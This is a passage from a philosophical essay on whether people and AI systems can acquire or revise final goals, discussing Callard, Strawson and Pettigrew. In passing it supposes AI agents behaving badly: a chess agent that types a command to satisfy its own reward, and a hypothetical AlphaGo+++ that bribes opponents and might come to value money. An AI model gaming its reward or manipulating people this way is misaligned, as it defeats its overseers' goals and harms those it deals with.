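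Agnes Callard disagrees with the picture of a single decision followed by a transformation. As Thomason explains in a review of Callard's *Aspiration*, people who decide to become parents imagine having children, spend time with other people's children and gradually learn what parenthood involves. Callard calls this gradual work aspiration. *Proleptic Reasons* gives the example of someone who sets out to appreciate classical music before fully grasping why it is worth appreciating. She knows there is something in the music she can't yet hear, and this gives her a reason to keep listening.

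### A new goal or an old one discovered?

Someone who changes in this way may be gaining a new final goal, or may be discovering what they cared about all along. Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson that seems to rule out deliberately acquiring a new value. If the new value follows from values the person already has, it isn't really new. If it doesn't, it must have come from chance or outside influence, so acquiring it wasn't the person's own doing.

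Some changes are clearly discoveries. Pettigrew's brother loathed broccoli and didn't want to learn to like it, because then he would eat it, and he hated it. This is a joke because he values enjoying his food throughout, and learning to like broccoli would change only what he enjoys. A banker who leaves Wall Street for clown school may also be acting on a wish he has had since he was a teenager. These people resemble the maze agent, which learned to prefer the far exit while its reward function stayed the same.

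Supporters of this reading can extend it to much larger changes. Häggström suggests that people try out different life goals because they lack clear insight into what they want, and stop when they find one that resonates with them. Dung suggests that a person's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. On either account, people who seem to revise their final goals are really finding better ways to satisfy them.

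This reading becomes less convincing when we try to specify what stays the same. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Aneri, must choose between becoming a conservation officer and joining the police, where she would come to value conformity much more. The most natural candidate for her constant goal is to get whatever she approves of at the time. Suppose conservation work would satisfy her present values at 6 out of 10, while police work would satisfy her later values at 7 but her present ones at only 3. With that goal, she would have to join the police. By the same reasoning, she should take a drug that would make her delighted with anything, just as the hedonistic chess agent types its command. Pettigrew objects that this goal gives no weight to her present values. If people would refuse the drug, they care about particular things as well as being satisfied, and those things can change.

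Callard accepts that new values can be genuinely new and looks for a way out of Strawson's dilemma. The music student's efforts succeed or fail by the standards of the music lover she is trying to become. She understands those standards poorly at first and better as she practises, with help from teachers and friends. Callard compares her to a boat that its sailors rebuild at sea. They can never step off it, but they needn't replace each plank with an identical one, and over time they could turn a rowing boat into a warship.

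Almost any new goal looks good to the person who has acquired it, so Callard needs something other than the later self's approval to distinguish learning to appreciate music from being talked into joining a cult. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects that Callard's aspirants have only an intellectual respect for what they pursue and no desire for it. A student who already enjoyed some music would be easier to understand, but her case would look more like the growth of a desire she already had.

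Both readings probably fit some people, but neither fully supports Müller and Cannon's argument. If people only discover what they already cared about, they aren't revising their final goals. AlphaGo+++ would have nothing similar to discover, because winning is its only goal. If people do acquire new final goals, they seem to do so through practice, company and feeling as well as thought. Dung points out that people and AI systems are very different, so a machine might match human reasoning without being open to change in these ways.

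A version of AlphaGo+++ that kept learning from experience might be open to such change. After years of games, it might come to care about its opponents and stop wanting to bribe them. But if bribes had often led to wins, it might also come to care about money. Greater intelligence would not by itself make the first change more likely than the second.
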